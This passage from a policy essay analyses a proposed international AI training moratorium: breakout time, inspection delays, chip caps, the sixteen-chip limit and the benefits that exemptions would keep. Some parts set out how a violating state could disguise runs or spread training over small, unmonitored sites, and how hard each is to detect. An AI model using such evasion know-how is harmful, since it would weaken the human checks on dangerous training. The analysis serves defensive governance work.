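Other governments have to detect the run, agree on a response and stop it within the breakout time. Detection at a declared site may be the quickest part, since the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated even caught most disguised runs within a day. The disguise hardest to detect would also require so much extra computing that a 58-day run would take about 110 to 210 days.

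A country could make substantial progress on a banned training run before inspectors arrive. Under the MIRI agreement, a country accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If inspectors then need to enter an undeclared site, the Executive Council must approve the visit, and the host has another 24 hours to let them in. In those six days, 100,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of a Grok 4-sized run, and a million chips could complete the run.

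The council can approve such an inspection only by consensus, so the US and China could each block a visit to its own territory. But the agreement lets a country with credible evidence act without waiting for the council. That country could impose sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centre. Threatening a nuclear power with such an attack would be very risky, and 58 days is not long to decide whether to do it.

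A country can also leave the agreement legally with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Otherwise, 100,000 chips could perform 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the notice period alone, enough for six training runs the size of Grok 4's. But a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

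The paper mentions three stronger safeguards that its draft leaves out. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or countries could put their data centres on foreign soil, as Plan A proposes. The first two could cut the response time from weeks to minutes, but a rival could also use them in an unrelated dispute, and a shutdown would cut off everyone's chatbots, including those used by hospitals.

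### Keep the chips, limit them or destroy them

The parties could keep the chips and monitor them, limit the links between them, cap their number or destroy them. Scher and colleagues chose monitoring, which lets people keep using existing models. It also gives countries a reason to join, because members may own large clusters and buy new chips while outsiders may not. Scher and colleagues think inspectors can track chips and check their use well enough that shutting everything down to lengthen the breakout time is not "clearly worth the cost". Operators would have to switch off any cluster that inspectors cannot check well enough. The researchers admit they may not have struck the best balance.

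Limiting the links would force a violator to rewire the data centre first, which on-site inspectors would probably notice. This protection weakens as developers learn to train with less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so the limits would still delay a violator somewhat today.

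A cap on numbers would have to be very low to make much difference. If a Grok 4-sized run is to take at least two years, no country could have more than

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 8,000 H100-equivalents

That is about half a percent of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so a cap at this level would end most of the inference that the moratorium is supposed to permit. The MIRI agreement lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production, but only to keep the total stock of chips from growing too much. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the longest warning, perhaps a decade or more, but it would also end nearly all AI services.

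The essay *AI breakout time*, published in September 2026, argues that negotiators should choose the warning time first and set the other limits to fit. It calls for at least two to three years before anyone could build an AI that improves itself without human help or enables attacks with biological weapons. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one year, the minimum the essay thinks slow institutions need. A two-month breakout time would fall far short of that minimum, even with excellent monitoring.

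The essay also notes that a good AI model helps its owner build a better one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the other half. Breakout time therefore depends as much on the permitted models as on the permitted chips. In the essay's example, a pause that allows GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might give the same warning time as one that allows the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

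The essay therefore suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's strongest models, though it calls this a gut instinct. A violator could still start from the best open-weight models, which the essay estimates are only six to eight months behind. Nobody has measured how many chips a better model is worth, so negotiators could not yet work out how to trade one against the other. But the essay does identify a real gap in the MIRI agreement, which allows FLOP limits to be lowered if methods improve but has no procedure for withdrawing an existing model.

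### The sixteen-chip limit

Monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about, so the MIRI agreement bans undeclared clusters faster than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and can probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

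Under the registration plan, authorities would start with the largest clusters, finding those above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years, although the agreement sets a deadline of 120 days. Authorities would register the smallest cluster in each of the first three groups just before it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but larger ones could reach that total before they are registered. A cluster of 900 chips, for example, would need only 13 days, but authorities might not find it until day 100.

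Some people think a limit of 16 chips is too strict. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about a thousand years on 16 chips, and models of that size have not caused a catastrophe. On 64 chips, it would still take about 250 years, or 25 if training became ten times as efficient. They think the agreement could therefore leave small companies and university departments alone with little risk.

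MIRI chose sixteen chips to fit a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, five hundred times less than Grok 4's training used. Sixteen chips would take two years to reach that limit, and 64 would take six months. MIRI expects training methods to keep improving. On the current trend of threefold gains in efficiency each year, a tenfold gain would take only about two years. After five years of such gains, sixteen chips could train a model to match Grok 4 in about four years, and 64 could do it in one. The case for a looser limit is therefore stronger if the agreement's restrictions on research succeed in slowing these gains.

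A violator could also spread training over many small sites, each below the limit, and connect them over the internet. The original draft banned this, but the owner of any one site could deny being part of a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. This would nearly double the network's cost and require five times as many sites. A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI considers it highly unlikely that all the technicians who visited them would keep quiet.

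These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from much smaller experiments. The chips for such a network may already exist, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A government could also protect its network from informers better than a company could.

### How harmless permissions add up

Suppose a country's companies use 100,000 chips to serve customers, its laboratories train approved models just below 10²⁴ FLOP, and its factories make replacements for worn-out chips. An inspector could find good reasons to permit each activity, but together they give the country the hardware, tested software, trained staff and spare parts for a frontier run.

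Although each approved run is only a five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's, these runs let engineers keep their training software working and practise fixing the failures that occur when many chips work together. Few people have this experience at the frontier. Scher and colleagues quote the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

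Leaving AI engineers without work could be worse, because another government might hire them. For this reason, from 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research. The same policy would make sense for AI engineers, but they could learn more from medium-sized training runs than most other jobs would require.

Chip production adds to the risk slowly. The MIRI agreement would allow chip replacement and "modest expansion". If that meant 10 percent a year, the fleet would be 2.6 times as large after ten years, and the training time would fall from 58 days to 22. If researchers had meanwhile found methods that needed a third as much computing, training an equally capable model would take about a week. Old chips could also add to the risk, so the agreement counts them as working until someone certifies that they have been destroyed.

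An authority that judged each permission separately would miss their combined effect. It should also ask how much an exemption would shorten the country's breakout time, even if the exempted model is harmless. A general model mislabelled as a narrow one would shorten that time further, because the violator could build on it.

One remedy is to keep approved training out of data centres that house large inference fleets. The Swiss protein laboratory's 2,000 H100s need fast links between them and could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, but they would take eight years to match Grok 4's training run. If the laboratory instead rented 2,000 chips in a data centre with 100,000, the operator would have a reason to install fast links there and to keep staff who know how to train models.

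## How much of AI's benefit would the exemptions preserve?

Every chip a moratorium leaves running shortens the warning time before a breakout, so it matters how much benefit those chips provide. Aguirre expects AI tools to deliver almost everything people want from AI, while Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up some benefits. Splitting the benefit into four parts makes this disagreement easier to judge.

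| Part of the benefit | Example | What protects it under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of today's models | More hospitals draft letters with a chatbot | Inference is a permitted activity |
| Cheaper use | The same letter costs a tenth as much | Very little; small training runs and better software might help |
| Better narrow models | A new protein model | Small runs are free, medium ones need approval, large ones need an exemption |
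| Abilities of future general models | A model that runs a drug programme by itself | Nothing |

### Wider use of today's models

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption is growing fast but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge the effect on national productivity to be small so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, agrees that the effect is small. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), he calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

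In an interview with Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, Furman estimated that perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not used it on a large scale, and some have become less productive for now because they pay staff to experiment with it. He argued that people are using only a small part of what existing models can do. People who favour a moratorium can take this as good news, because it means that much of the models' value is still to come even if they never improve again.

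Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent a year to 2.5 percent. Over ten years, the extra percentage point would make an hour of work about 10 percent more productive than it would otherwise be. His forecast does not account for a ban, so some of that gain may depend on better models.

Other economists read the same statistics differently. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that the United States is already on the rising part of a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while companies learn to use a new technology and then climbs. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he could find no AI miracle in the figures for 2024 and 2025, and that productivity had since got worse.

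Trials in schools measure the effect of AI more directly, and their results are mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year of progress. Stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations.

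Schools could spend years finding out why the Sierra Leone lessons worked and the university course did not, without needing a new model. But the trials also show that being allowed to use a model does not guarantee any benefit from it.

The value of letting companies keep using existing models depends on why they use AI so little now. If they are slow to retrain staff and reorganise their work, existing models will become more useful every year as companies adapt. If the models are not reliable enough, adoption may stall until better ones arrive. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A hospital can still save time with a model that drafts letters for a doctor to check, but it gains much less if it wanted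 the model to handle whole cases.

### Cheaper use

Falling prices bring AI to people who could not afford it before. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

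But Luna was a new model, and a moratorium might have prevented it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used more than 21,000 list prices to separate price cuts on existing models from the arrival of better ones. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year. The average price, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 percent a year, and all of that drop came from newer, more capable models. If a ban in January 2025 had left only price cuts on existing models, the science question would still have cost about 27 cents in July 2026.

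The 40 percent and 13-fold estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the list price per token of models at every level of quality, while Roodman and Bye track the price paid by a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all, but Zhu's data covered too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold estimate.

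A third study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), helps show which causes of the decline a ban would remove. It found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It attributes about a 3-fold yearly fall to better algorithms and the rest to better chips and stronger competition. Without the better algorithms, the cost would have fallen about 1.7-fold to 3.3-fold a year. The table applies several such rates to work that costs $100 today.

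| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye's average | 5 cents |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye's rate for a level of performance that is two years old | About $1 |
| 3.3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' higher estimate, without better algorithms | About $2.70 |
| 1.7-fold | Their lower estimate, without better algorithms | About $22 |
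| 7 percent | Zhu's rate for existing models | $81 |

The second row matters even without a ban. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and much more slowly later, perhaps because the first company to reach that level can charge a premium. Price declines for today's abilities would therefore have slowed anyway.

Under the MIRI agreement, prices would probably follow one of the last three rows, moving to the lower rows as the years passed. The agreement restricts research into faster chips, and competition can only push a price down to the cost of providing the service. Some gains from algorithms would survive. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation among these gains, and a company could still distil an old model into a small one within the limits. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models for a home graphics card were a year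 or less behind the frontier. Today's best models might reach home computers in the same way, depending on how much computing the small versions need.

A ban would also free chips that now train models. OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training in 2025, so it could roughly double the computing it uses to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so this one-time doubling would equal less than six months of recent growth. If chip production then slowed while more people wanted to use AI, prices could still rise.

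### Better narrow models

Most scientific models fit within the MIRI agreement's limits, so the agreement would preserve their benefits fairly well in fields that have good data of their own. The benefits to health would come slowly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in a paper on when to build superintelligence that many medical advances have to pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. A drug that a narrow model helps design in the first year of a ban might not reach patients until the ban is over.

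For the same reason, few patients would die because of a short ban on stronger models while it lasted. Most of the deaths would come later, because drugs that scientists would have discovered during those years would arrive late.

Narrow models could also make a moratorium less harmful by lowering people's risk of dying while it lasts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines that people become confident they can slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if general AI is still decades away. Still, the possibility is a good reason to give medical models priority when an authority can grant only a few exemptions.

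### Abilities that only new general models would have

Recent results in mathematics suggest what benefits a halt would prevent. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in December 2026. The same week, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. According to *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026), a team of AI agents produced the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

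Older models probably could not have done this, although no published test seems to have given them the same problems and amount of computing. They score low on other tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz.

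An older model with enough computing might have managed some of the work behind a record in the study of elliptic curves. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how AI-assisted searches raised the record "rank" of such a curve from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

Verified software is useful immediately, while new mathematical proofs may have few practical uses for years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that verifying the seL4 operating system kernel once took 20 person-years.

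Under a ban that started now, Claude could still verify thousands more libraries, because that would count as wider use of an existing model. If the ban had started before anyone trained a model capable of such proofs, none of this work would have been possible. The start date therefore determines which abilities count as existing ones. Each month of delay brings some benefits under the exemptions, but it also leaves more dangerous models in use.

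Past progress gives a rough idea of how far models might advance without a ban, though nobody can list the abilities they would gain. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, the frontier has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Five more years at that pace would add 70 points, nearly seven times the gap between o1-mini and o3, two OpenAI models released seven months apart. However, the index measures test scores, not practical value, and a 70-point gain could be worth a great deal or surprisingly little to a hospital.

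### An illustration of benefits over time

These invented numbers show how the four parts combine. Suppose that without a ban, AI's yearly benefit would double each year, from 1 unit in the first year to 16 in the fifth. With a ban, people would keep finding new uses for existing and narrow models until the yearly benefit leveled off at 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
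|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| Ban with exemptions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

The exemptions preserve all of AI's benefit for the first three years, because people have not yet exhausted the benefits of existing AI. Over five years they preserve 15 of 31 units of benefit, or about half, and in the fifth year alone they preserve a quarter.

The share depends on the ceiling and on the length of the ban:

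| Yearly benefit levels off at | Share kept over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 2% |
| 4 | 100% | 48% | 3% |
| 8 | 100% | 74% | 6% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 11% |

The ceiling greatly affects how much of the benefit the exemptions preserve over five years, but over ten years they preserve little under any ceiling. Scher and colleagues say their halt could last for decades, so on these assumptions their exemptions would preserve a tiny share of the benefit.

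Much of this result depends on the assumption that the benefit doubles every year. If the benefit instead grew by one unit a year (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), a ceiling of 4 would preserve 93 percent of it over five years and 62 percent over ten. Test scores have risen quickly, but Furman's forecast for productivity looks more like steady growth than yearly doubling.

The totals also leave out what happens after the ban. If the doubling resumed as soon as a five-year ban ended, the sixth year would bring 8 units instead of 32. The world would stay two years behind its path without a ban, because the yearly benefit from existing models would have stopped growing for only two years. If researchers had found better methods during the ban, the world might catch up, though a sudden jump in ability would create new dangers.

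None of these numbers include the harm that a moratorium is meant to prevent. A single catastrophe could outweigh all 31 units.

### The lives lost by waiting

Amodei began as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he was convinced it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. Many people in the industry have similar hopes. If they are right, a long moratorium would lead to deaths that a future model could have prevented.

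Bostrom makes this case in the most detail. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it, since about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it immediately, with a probability x that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

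(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than 33 percent.

In Bostrom's model, waiting makes sense if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die. For most starting assumptions, the best delay is no more than a few years. Very slow safety research is a reason to build sooner, because waiting then achieves little. But if the initial risk is very high and falls slowly, the best delay is much longer. Scher and colleagues believe the world is in roughly that situation, so they could accept much of Bostrom's reasoning and still want a halt lasting decades.

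Bostrom supports some pauses. In many cases, he would have companies move quickly until they can build human-level AI, then wait a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that wait, when researchers can study the system that worries them. A training moratorium would stop development before anyone had such a system.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. Bostrom acknowledges in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he leaves out important factors, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

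Sixty-two million is also an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay could cause. The toll would be that high only if superintelligence would prevent nearly every death soon after it arrived, and existing and narrow models would prevent none in the meantime. Carlsmith starts from nearly the same death rate and still favours waiting several years.

The argument for waiting is strongest early in a ban, because companies, schools and hospitals have hardly begun to use existing models, and new medicines would be in trials for years anyway. The argument that a ban delays cures grows stronger each year, as existing models get closer to the limit of what they can do and the missed discoveries begin to matter.

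### Who bears the loss

Allowing people to run existing models protects those who already benefit from them. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service, for example, would lose little under a moratorium. A patient with an untreatable disease would gain much less from being allowed to use existing models, since they have not found a cure.

Slower price cuts would hurt poor people most. A rich company can pay today's prices for a model that saves its staff time, but a school system in Sierra Leone may have to wait until an AI tutor costs a hundredth as much as it does now. Even if a treaty protected the school system's right to use the tutor, it might never be able to afford it.

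Exemptions for narrow models would favour fields with plenty of specialised data, such as protein research. They would do less for robotics and mathematics, which rely more on general models. Small laboratories would also be at a disadvantage if they lacked the money to wait long for approval.

Losing future general models would most harm people who cannot wait for them. Bostrom lists the old, the sick and the poor among those who should prefer earlier superintelligence, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later attempt. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger. A healthy 20-year-old could wait out a ten-year moratorium and has more years to lose in a catastrophe.

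Investors would also lose heavily. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power and chips between 2025 and 2032. Existing data centres would still earn money from permitted inference, but much of the projected spending depends on continued growth. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

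Some of those costs would reach people who own no shares and never use AI. Furman ran a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model and found that data centre construction and the accompanying stock market boom have together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If both booms ended, he would expect roughly the reverse, but faster. Allowing people to keep using old models would do little to prevent this, because most of the gain comes from what investors expect AI to become.
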